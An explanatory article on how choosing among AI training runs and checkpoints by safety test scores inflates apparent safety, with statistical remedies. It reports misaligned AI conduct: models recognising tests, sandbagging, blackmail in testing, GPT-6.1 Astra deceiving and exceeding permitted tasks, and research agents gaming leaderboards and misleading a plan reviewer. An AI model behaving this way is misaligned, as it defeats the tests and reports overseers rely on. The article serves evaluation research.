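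A developer's choice among runs also depends on how much the candidates differ in their awareness of being tested. Awareness that affects all 20 runs' scores equally, like any shared error, leaves their order unchanged. Checkpoints from one run are more likely to differ in awareness. Hua, discussing Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, notes that internal features related to evaluations became more active during post-training, as the model voiced awareness more often. A late checkpoint of such a run could outscore an early one because it was safer or because it was better at recognising the test.

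## How AI developers choose which model to release

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 started a public argument about how much a developer learns when its final model passes safety tests. The model's system card was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. In a passage that Gruber (2025) quotes, the company described testing "continuously throughout finetuning" and reported on both the final model and earlier trends. None of the snapshots, Anthropic's term for the checkpoints it tests, showed significant signs of systematic deception, hidden goals or sandbagging (hiding abilities during a test). According to *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, Anthropic also contracted the AI testing organisation Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot for sabotage.

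### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

A critic objected that this process seemed to have a hidden stopping rule. Anthropic would test a snapshot, use the results to adjust the training, and release the model once it passed enough tests. Any model released this way will have passed the tests, so passing is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The model might have recognised the tests and behaved well to get released, or learned to behave well only in the situations tested. It might also have been the first snapshot to pass by chance, in which case it would fail similar tests as often as earlier snapshots did.

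One co-author of the assessment replied that the team had mostly relied on automated searches for inputs that made the model misbehave, and on people probing it by hand, rather than on a fixed set of tests. This is how the team discovered that Opus 4 could take drastic action on its own initiative, and it never built a test set for that behaviour. A search that adapts to each new snapshot is harder to overfit than a list of 500 prompts, because it keeps producing new ones. But the co-author conceded that the same problem remains, because a developer could keep training until its best attackers fail.

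The same co-author said that the team had not iterated very hard against the assessment. Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in testing. The team did some general training meant to improve the model's character, but did not target the blackmail specifically. It didn't understand why the model did it, and its only available fix was to train on close copies of the test, which it considered too narrow. Publishing a failure that the developer left in place is fairly good evidence that the developer did not keep training until the model passed that test. The co-author accepted that the critic's description fit some ordinary behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests.

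Another co-author argued that the earlier snapshots made hidden deception less likely, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped at some point in development. This argument's strength depends on how independent the snapshots are. If a deceptive model had a 20% chance of a visible slip at each of ten snapshots, and the slips were independent, the team would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one. If either all the snapshots slipped or none did, the chance would still be 20%. Snapshots of one run are closely related, so the true figure could be well below 89%.

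The snapshots also weaken the idea that Opus 4 was selected for a lucky pass on the deception tests. Selection can favour a lucky pass only if other candidates fail, and Anthropic reported no snapshot that failed on deception. The pass is therefore as informative as it would be without selection, though that may be little if the model recognised the tests. The objection is stronger for harmful requests. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic as listing a willingness to follow clearly harmful instructions among its most concerning findings, and the team did train against this behaviour.

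The co-authors agreed with the critic on some points. The team had not strictly separated the tests that guided training from the tests that judged the result, and it had not held any back until the end. When one test had strongly influenced training, the team gave more weight to others. Its rule was to stop once it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. Because such a rule depends on judgement, nobody can calculate how often it would let an unsafe model through.

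The co-authors also stressed that the assessment was not a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The argument for releasing Opus 4 was mainly that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. One co-author agreed that these methods would not catch every problem in future models that can hide their aims.

That argument from limited ability is harder to make for newer models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra* that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm by itself if misaligned. OpenAI therefore relies on a high standard of alignment, with monitoring and containment as a second layer of defence. How a developer used the alignment tests matters more when the release depends heavily on the model being aligned.

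### What system cards reported in 2026

Anthropic continued to test snapshots for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026, which thezvi quotes. It checked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, drawn from two partly trained snapshots and the final one. Including the earlier snapshots covers more of the training run but leaves fewer transcripts from the model that people will use. thezvi objects that the check depends on a model revealing in its visible reasoning that it is holding back, which it may stop doing when the check matters most.

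Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk assessment partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new concerning alignment properties. The comparison draws on evidence from more than one model, but any blind spot in the tests of Fable 5 carries over to the assessment of Opus 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some reassuring conclusions in that earlier card rest on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. The paper claims that the card is more reassuring than the evidence supports, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

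OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, against jailbreaks from previous testing periods and new rounds of automated attacks, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The old jailbreaks can show whether known weaknesses are still closed, but OpenAI has had time to train against them, so the new attacks are better evidence about undiscovered weaknesses. New attacks matter most after a new pretraining run, since Chang and colleagues found that the most effective jailbreaks differ between pretraining runs.

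OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers tests of whether the model respects warnings and restrictions, a simulation based on internal use of the company's programming tool, and outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A developer has less opportunity to tune a model to an outside organisation's test, unless it sees the results for many earlier versions.

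According to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI updated some alignment tests on 22 September and added Astra's results on the new versions. It had decided to release Astra nearly three weeks earlier, so these results could not have influenced that decision, which removes one source of bias. They can still influence the choice of later models. On the same day, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had configured the earlier tests wrongly. Such errors can affect a choice between models as much as sampling noise does.

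*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* raises a different objection, that both OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn general conclusions about alignment from scores on everyday tasks. If that is right, even a perfectly unbiased score would leave open the more important question of what a model would do in rarer and more dangerous situations, because the tests only measure how it behaves in ordinary work.

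### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and that in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when doing so was unsafe. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards.

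OpenAI had a model nearly ready for release, found that it fell short, and held it back. This process was closer to a pass mark than the one for Opus 4, and it shows that the tests could stop a release.

If OpenAI chose GPT-6 Astra partly for its results on the tests later used to compare it with its successor, GPT-6.1, luck in Astra's results could explain part of the gap between the two models. But OpenAI also described specific faults in GPT-6.1 and judged them against its own standard, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

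GPT-6.1 had improved on what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called model laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. According to Mint, she described a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. If the versions that persist most also overstep most, choosing versions by the number of tasks they complete will favour the ones that overstep. The released model will then be safer than the average version only if a safety test more than offsets this effect.

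### What a pass by the next model shows

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training its most capable systems and only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. That left little time for a new pretraining run, so GPT-6.2 probably builds on an existing base model. Bloomberg doesn't report whether this was GPT-6.1's base model.

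Suppose further training is equally likely to fix the cause of a failure or only its symptoms. In this example, which uses invented figures, a model with the cause fixed has a 90% chance of passing the original tests and the same chance of passing a new set. A model that has only learned to avoid the detected behaviour has an 80% chance of passing the original tests and a 30% chance of passing the new ones. If the model passes the original tests, the probability that the cause is fixed rises only from 50% to 53%. If it passes the new tests, the probability rises from 50% to 75%.

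A shared base model would be another reason for caution, because a successor to GPT-6.1 could inherit undiscovered faults from it, as Chang and colleagues' models shared the weak points of their base model. However, a developer responding to a failure would change the training much more than those researchers did.

A developer could also pass the test by making the model more passive, since a model that stops at every obstacle will rarely exceed its authority. It would therefore help to know whether a successor is as persistent as GPT-6.1. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is its most capable model for complex professional work, which suggests that it did not simply become passive, but this claim about performance doesn't cover how the model treats limits on its authority.

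GPT-6.2 scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. A successful repair would produce such scores, but GPT-6.2's greater evaluation awareness could also have produced them.

### An automated search with one untouched test

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. The work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic and covered ten alignment failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The experiment is useful for studying selection because the researchers recorded every candidate and did not use one kind of test to choose among them.

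For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, an agent looked at what the others had tried, wrote down a new training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program tested the result on three to five benchmarks and posted the scores on a shared leaderboard. The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions. They continued until the scores stopped rising, for up to 48 hours.

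The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

headroom closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raises a score from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An agent therefore couldn't get a top score by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The program also rejected methods that caused a statistically clear drop in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

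For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. They chose whichever of the three leading methods scored best on it for further testing, so the hidden benchmark served as a validation set. The final test, which they did not use to select anything, was Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

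The table gives the best overall score for each failure, as Chen and colleagues report it, and what was new about the hidden benchmark.

| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Headroom closed by the best | What the hidden benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | An agent using tools |
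| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | An unfamiliar type of jailbreak |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Another privacy law |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | New games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | Repeated pressure from the user |

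For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This result is free of the winner's curse because the hidden scores were not used to select that method. The methods also reduced the unwanted behaviour in nearly all of the Petri comparisons, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden items came from the same source as the visible ones, so these results are weaker evidence that the gains carry over than those for failures such as prompt injection, where the hidden test had a different format.

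### How much of the winning score was luck

Chen and colleagues warn that each winning score is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. They don't estimate the bias, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The benchmarks average around 200 items. If a method raises the score on each of three such benchmarks from 50% to 80%, it closes 60% of the headroom. The noise in each new score is about 2.8 points, or 5.7 points of headroom, and combining the three benchmarks reduces it to about 3.3 points of headroom. If all 150 methods were equally good and had independent noise, the winner's result would be too high by almost 9 points of headroom.

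The real inflation is probably smaller, because the methods differed a lot in quality and were all tested on the same questions. Most of the gain on jailbreaks would remain after subtracting an error of that size, but the error could be a substantial part of the 26% for sycophancy.

The winner's curse also affects the comparison with human researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the headroom and the best human idea closed 10%, far too large a gap to be due to luck. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%, so luck is harder to rule out. The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the people could not test and revise their ideas.

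Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. An automated monitor and a full review of each suspicious case identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. In other cases, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans, or did both. The researchers reported no methods that came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

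### Searching against a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the agents optimise only one benchmark. On prompt injection, where a model wrongly follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on the benchmark it was optimised for. Little of this gain carried over to two other benchmarks not used in the search. The method closed 2.0% of the headroom on one and −11.9% on the other, where the model did worse than before training.

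They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents. Each team worked on a different benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods.

| Benchmark the team optimised | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

A developer who looked only at the optimised benchmark would have thought each team's winner was much safer. The researchers also tested each winner on three measures that its team had not optimised. On average, these scores changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average combines resistance to jailbreaks with ordinary helpfulness, because one of the three scores is how often the model answers harmless requests. For each team, one score improved and two got worse.

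This result is worse than in the main experiment, where the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once and the gains carried over. The difference supports using varied tests. However, how far a gain carried over also depended on which benchmark the agents optimised, and Chen and colleagues say this is hard to predict.

### The top of the leaderboard and the middle

For two failures, the researchers ran 100 Petri audits on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer.

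| Method's place on the leaderboard | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method made the models much safer than the bottom one did, but there was almost no difference between the middle and top methods. On prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the top method by 6.6. On deception, the top method scored slightly worse than the middle one, although the two results are within each other's margin of error.

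For prompt injection, the scores were already close to the best possible value of 1, so the winner had little room to stand out. That doesn't explain the result for deception, where luck and test-specific behaviour are more plausible reasons. Chen and colleagues leave the question open, because four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell whether there was a small further gain or none. The lowest-ranked deception method improved scores on every benchmark that the agents optimised, yet the audit found the resulting model significantly more deceptive than the untrained one.

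The experiment also included a second search on sycophancy, in which the agents could train only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The best of these scored higher on the optimised benchmarks than the original winner but did worse in the Petri audits and was barely better than the untrained model. In a search on power seeking with the same restriction, the best method matched the original winner's benchmark score and produced a much safer model. The benchmark scores would not have identified the safer method in either case.

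### Winners that only just meet the other requirements

Selecting for safety can also reduce a model's other abilities by as much as the other requirements allow. All ten reported methods made the model worse at following detailed instructions, and five lowered its score by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the capability check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could not detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in the models' abilities but does not prove that those abilities were unchanged.

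Excessive refusal had a larger effect. In another run, 12 agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to avoid ten kinds of harm at once. On a scale where 100 would mean removing all the measured harm, the highest score was 48.0, but the program rejected that model because it refused too many harmless requests. The best model that met every requirement scored 21.6 and barely met the limit on refusals. In a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner met that limit by 0.001 on a 10-point scale.

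A model that narrowly passes a limit on refusing harmless requests has probably had some luck on that measurement too. The winner's curse can therefore affect a requirement as well as the main score, and the winning model may refuse harmless requests somewhat more often than its result suggests. A developer who releases the safest-looking model that is still helpful enough faces the same bias.

### The same search on an unfinished Claude model

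Chen and colleagues finally applied their method to a model closer to release. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

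This time, the search optimised for Petri scores, so the 65% is a selection score, the best of more than 50 attempts. The released model did not come from this search, so the comparison somewhat favours Sonnet 5's version. The researchers rejected any version that showed more evaluation awareness than the original checkpoint, which removes one way to gain points without becoming safer. They did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

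## Ways to choose a run and still measure it fairly

Chen and colleagues could trust their final audits because they hadn't used them to choose a method. Any developer can remove luck from a chosen run's score in the same way, by fixing the choice, drawing new prompts from the same source as the old ones, scoring the run once and reporting that score. The score is unbiased as long as nobody changes the choice afterwards. If a team dislikes the result and tries its second-best run on the same prompts, it is now using the new prompts to choose a run.

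A fresh test uses prompts that could have helped choose the run. In the 20-run example, a team that chooses on 400 prompts gets a winner about 3.0 points better than the average run. If it chooses on 200 and keeps 200 for the fresh test, the winner is 2.6 points better. Holding back those prompts therefore lowers the winner's real quality by about 0.4 points, and the fresh score still has a standard error of almost 2 points.

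### Correcting the original score

A team with no prompts to spare can use shrinkage, which estimates the luck in the winning score and subtracts it by moving the score towards the average of all the runs. In earlier examples the spread of true values was assumed to be known, but a team can estimate it from its own scores. Suppose 20 runs are each tested on 200 prompts. Their scores average 90% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the winner handled 191 prompts safely, or 95.5%.

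1. The variance from noise is 90 × 10 / 200 = 4.5.
2. The variance of the scores is 2.9² = 8.4, which leaves 3.9 for real differences between runs.
3. The real share of the winner's lead is 3.9 / 8.4, or 46%.
4. The corrected score is 90 + 0.46 × 5.5, or about 92.6%.

Xu and colleagues describe a version that works with counts:

corrected score = (*x* + *a*) / (*N* + *a* + *b*)

Here *x* is the number of prompts out of *N* that the run handled safely, and *a* and *b* describe the whole group of runs. In the example, *a* is about 207 and *b* is about 23, which is like adding 230 imaginary prompts to the run's results, with 90% of them handled safely. The result is again 92.6%.

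Shrinkage assumes that the runs form one group whose true values roughly follow a bell curve. It also depends on a good estimate of the spread, which is hard to get from a few runs. With 20 runs, an ordinary error in that estimate could put the corrected score anywhere between 91.1% and 93.3%.

Xu and colleagues used the *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap to estimate score inflation on public leaderboards. The method starts from a table with a row for each of the *N* tasks and a column for each model, and it does not assume a normal distribution.

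1. Draw *m* tasks at random, with replacement, where *m* is smaller than *N*. Keep every model's result on each task.
2. Find the model with the highest score on these tasks, and subtract its score on all *N* tasks.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*), because *m* tasks give noisier scores than *N* do, and subtract the result from the winner's score.

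With 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues draw 268 for each bootstrap sample. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500, which tends to correct too little for selection bias. When two models are equally good, the gap between their observed scores is due to chance, but an ordinary bootstrap resamples as if the leader were truly better. In smaller samples, the noise is large relative to that gap, so the two models switch ranks about as often as they should.

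The method assumes that the set of models is fixed and that the tasks are independent draws from one larger pool. The models' results on the same task can depend on each other in any way.

Xu and colleagues compared several corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores of all 173 models. One correction, repeated splitting, averages the drop in the winner's score between random halves of the tasks and scales it to the size of the full test. The table gives percentage points for the top-ranked model, and the typical error is the root-mean-square error.

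| Correction | Amount subtracted | Average overstatement left | Typical error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting | 1.35 | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage did badly here, probably because the 173 models differed so widely that fitting a single curve to all of them removed almost none of the leader's advantage. Runs from one recipe are closer to a single group, so shrinkage should work better on them. No correction brought the typical error below 1.5 points, because removing the bias leaves the ordinary noise in the score.

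The best *m* depends on how close the runs are. In another simulation with 500 tasks and 20 equally good models, the usual choice of *m* gave errors almost a quarter larger than *m* = 22. The bootstrap can also subtract too much when one model is clearly ahead. With two models 10 points apart, the true bias was less than 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, correct the interval around the winning score instead of the score itself. The standard cautious method widens every candidate's interval until all of them are likely to be right at once. For 20 candidates with normally distributed noise, a 95% interval then extends 3.02 standard errors either side of the score instead of 1.96. That is wasteful if most of the candidates never had a chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction finds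 the lower end of the interval as follows:

1. Work out the margin that would cover all the remaining candidates at once.
2. If the worst of them trails the leader by more than four times this margin, drop it. Deduct a small amount from the 5% error allowance, for the chance that its score was badly wrong.
3. Repeat until the worst remaining candidate is close enough to the leader, and use the margin at that point.

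The upper end works similarly, with twice the margin as the limit. If 17 of the 20 candidates trailed by 25 standard errors, the method would drop them and the margin would shrink to 2.39 standard errors. The method needs a known limit on how often scores stray by a given amount, but it works however the candidates' errors depend on each other. The same calculation gives a list of candidates that could truly be the best. For win rates on Chatbot Arena in 2024, Zrnic and Fithian got a list of six models where the standard method gave nine.

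The zoom correction does little for runs that differ only by seed. The 20 runs' scores on 500 prompts ranged from 89% to 95%, a spread of about five standard errors, so no run is far enough behind the winner to drop. The winner's interval is about 91.3% to 98.7%, the same as under the standard method.

### Limiting what a reused test gives away

These corrections don't account for earlier scores that influenced later runs. A team that wants to keep using the same test can protect it by limiting what each query reveals.

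Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, from 2015, uses an open set of prompts that the team can study freely and a hidden set that only a program can read. When the team submits a model, the program compares its scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than some tolerance, such as 3 points, the program returns the open score, and the team learns only that it has not overfitted much. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. It also adds noise to the tolerance, so the team can't work out the hidden score by submitting models close to the limit. When the budget runs out, the team needs a new hidden set.

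A team can ask a very large number of questions this way, as long as few of its models overfit. But the noise must be large enough to hide the effect of any single prompt, so the method works better with many thousands of prompts than with a few hundred.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method in which the leaderboard shows only the best score so far. If a new model beats that score by at least a fixed step, such as one point, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it keeps showing the old one, so the developer can't tell how far the model fell short.

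Suppose the record starts at 90% and the step is one point. The record can rise at most ten times, so 20 submissions have about 30 million possible outcomes, or 25 bits of information. Exact scores on 500 prompts could carry up to 179 bits. By the earlier counting argument, the guaranteed margin of error for the 20 models falls from about 35 points with exact scores to about 15. That is still wide, though real errors are usually much smaller.

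Both methods fail if someone reads the answers to the hidden prompts. They also do nothing about test-specific behaviour, which raises the score on both the open and hidden sets.

### Measuring the result of a search

An automated search often ends with a shortlist of good candidates. SIREN, which Zhang and colleagues propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, estimates how well such a shortlist will do on new items:

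1. Stop the search and freeze the shortlist.
2. Take a pool of items that the search never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score the candidates on one half and give each a weight, which is higher for higher scores.
4. Score the candidates on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

To put an interval around the estimate, a program repeatedly gives the test items random weights and approximates how much the estimate would change, without rerunning the search.

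SIREN weights the candidates rather than picking a single winner, because a tiny change in scores can switch the winner when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations with near-ties, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time when it used weights.

The weights also change what SIREN measures. With the default setting, two candidates that score 95% and 90% get weights of 51% and 49%. The estimate is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, which is the wrong number for a developer who will release only the top candidate.

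For one kind of search on mathematics questions, the highest score exceeded SIREN's reference value by 3.06 points on average, partly because the best candidate really is better than the average one. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for reporting the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. These errors were probably small mainly because both methods used items that the search had not touched.

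SIREN's guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist, so a second search could turn out better or worse. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

### What a developer has to record

Shrinkage requires the scores of all the runs, because the average and spread of the survivors alone are misleading. The bootstrap requires every run's result on every prompt. If a team deletes the results of the 19 losing runs, nobody can apply either correction later. When a developer stops at the first run that passes, the number of earlier failures matters just as much, because many failures suggest that safe runs are rare.

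Checkpoints count as candidates, and so do runs stopped early because of a poor score. If scores guided later runs, the team also needs a log of every look at the test. The log should record whether people saw a verdict, a score or the failed answers, and what they changed afterwards. Before training starts, the team should write down the number of runs, the pass mark and the rule for choosing a run. Otherwise the team can easily decide later that a disappointing run must have been faulty and leave it out of the count.

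### Tests with different weaknesses

Using more than one kind of test reduces the effect of test-specific behaviour on the choice of run. In the earlier example where runs differed more in fit to the test than in safety, the winner on 200 prompts was 0.64 points safer than the average run. With 600 prompts of the same kind, it would be 0.80 points safer. If the team instead divided the 600 prompts among three tests with independent weaknesses and chose by the average score, the winner would be 1.00 points safer. The gain is smaller with real tests, because tests written by the same people tend to share weaknesses.

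A developer can also keep one kind of test out of the selection, as Chen and colleagues did. The winner may score lower on that test simply because the test is harder. To check, the developer can give the same test to an ordinary run. If the winner's score drops several points more than the ordinary run's, some of its lead probably came from fitting the other tests.

A model can still guess what a secret test contains, as GPT-5.5 did with one of the GPU programs. A test is stronger if its cases are drawn after the developer has committed to a run, from a range too large to list, such as random combinations of languages, tools, roles and document lengths.

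Even this will miss some behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, point out that no fixed set of tests can reliably find behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a 500-prompt test has about a 5% chance of including it. They instead train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. It detected all seven behaviours that they had planted in copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The add-on needs the model's fine-tuning data and sometimes produces false reports, but prompt tests have different weaknesses, so the two methods complement each other.

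### When both halves share the same mistake

Splitting one data set into two halves removes luck, but it doesn't help if the measure itself is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines this problem in work on assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find jobs. Past records show whether each person found work in the city they went to, but not what would have happened elsewhere. Researchers fill the gap with a predictive model, choose the assignments with the best predicted results, and then use predictions again to estimate the improvement.

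To avoid the winner's curse, an analyst can train one model on half the records to make choices and a second on the other half to evaluate them. This removes errors from noise in one half, but the two models can still share a systematic error. For example, if both overestimate how easily young refugees find work in small cities, the first model will recommend placing them there and the second will predict that they do well. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when analysts split the data.

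They also simulated refugee data in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual evaluation still reported gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range reported in published work. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported improvements from such decisions, 53 relied on predicted outcomes. The published gains may still be real, and one refugee-matching team responded to the critique with new estimates that did not depend on a predictive model.

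A team choosing among 20 finished runs can see how every run answers every prompt. If the marking is correct, the team can choose a run using some of the prompts and measure it fairly on the rest. This can fail if an AI judge makes the same mistake on both sets. Suppose two runs each handle 90% of harmful requests safely, but one begins its harmful answers with a warning, so the judge mistakes half of them for refusals. That run will score about 95% on both sets. The team will find no inflation in the score and will keep that run, even though it is no safer than the other.

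A second judge from the same family, or one trained on the same labels, may make the same mistake as the first, so people should check a random sample of the winner's passes. In the example, about one pass in 19 is wrong, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one wrong pass. The team should also check a losing run to see whether the error favours the winner.

### Testing the recipe

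In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025) proposes testing the training process instead of the model it produces. Researchers would run the whole process many times, each time in a different simulated world with its own synthetic training data and simulated people. For each world, they would write a program that checks whether the outcome was a failure, such as an AI taking control.

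If the worlds are drawn at random from some distribution, testing the process without seeing a failure puts an upper bound on how often it is likely to fail. A process that fails in 5% of worlds has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 random draws without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 worlds.

The guarantee extends to the real world only if the real world could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the simulations. Kalai acknowledges this, and that the simulations could be too simple or too strict. He argues that testing in a wide range of imperfect worlds may still catch problems, whereas a single simulation gives no guarantee if it is wrong.

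Every run counts in such a test, so the recipe can't pass just because of one lucky run. But if the developer intends to train 20 models and keep the best, that selection is part of the process, so each simulated world needs 20 runs.

Kalai describes the proposal as expensive but does not estimate the cost. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 GPU hours per run for 7-billion-parameter models. At that rate, pretraining 59 models would take 885,000 GPU hours, and pretraining 300 would take 4.5 million. Frontier models need far more computing per run, so repeating their pretraining dozens of times is unrealistic. A developer could repeat only the post-training, but the runs would then share a base model and probably most of its weaknesses. It could also use much smaller models, but it would not know how far the results apply to the large one.

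### After a reserved test has guided a fix

If a developer uses a failure on a reserved test to decide what to fix, a later pass on that test is much weaker evidence. Ignoring the failure would be worse, so any developer who finds a serious fault this way loses the test as an independent check.

Some developers could rotate tests, keeping several in reserve and retiring each one after it has guided a fix. A retired test is still useful for noticing when an old fault comes back. But a developer who expects three rounds of repairs needs at least four tests, and these will differ in difficulty, so comparing a new model with an old one means running both on the new test. Rotation also achieves little if the same people write all the tests in the same style.

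Delaying feedback lets a developer use the same test more times and still measure fairly. The testers report only whether each model passed, and they release the failed answers after the developer has settled on a final version. If the developer stops at the first pass, every earlier verdict was a failure, so the verdicts can have led to only one sequence of models. The margin of error then grows with the number of attempts as slowly as it would for a list of models fixed in advance. For ten attempts on 500 prompts, it is about 8 points. However, the developer must fix a fault without knowing what it is, which discourages narrow patches but may take many more runs. If people are already using a related model, withholding the details of a dangerous failure would also put them at risk.

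Outside evaluators have less reason to want a model to pass, and they can write new tests without showing them to the developer. However, a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to read the test prompts in its logs. And if the evaluators use the same AI judge as the developer, they will repeat the judge's mistakes.

A pass-or-fail result from an outside evaluator may be enough for minor failures, but after a serious one the developer needs details of what went wrong and an unused test for the repaired model. Only rotating tests provides both, so the next test should be ready before anyone runs the current one.
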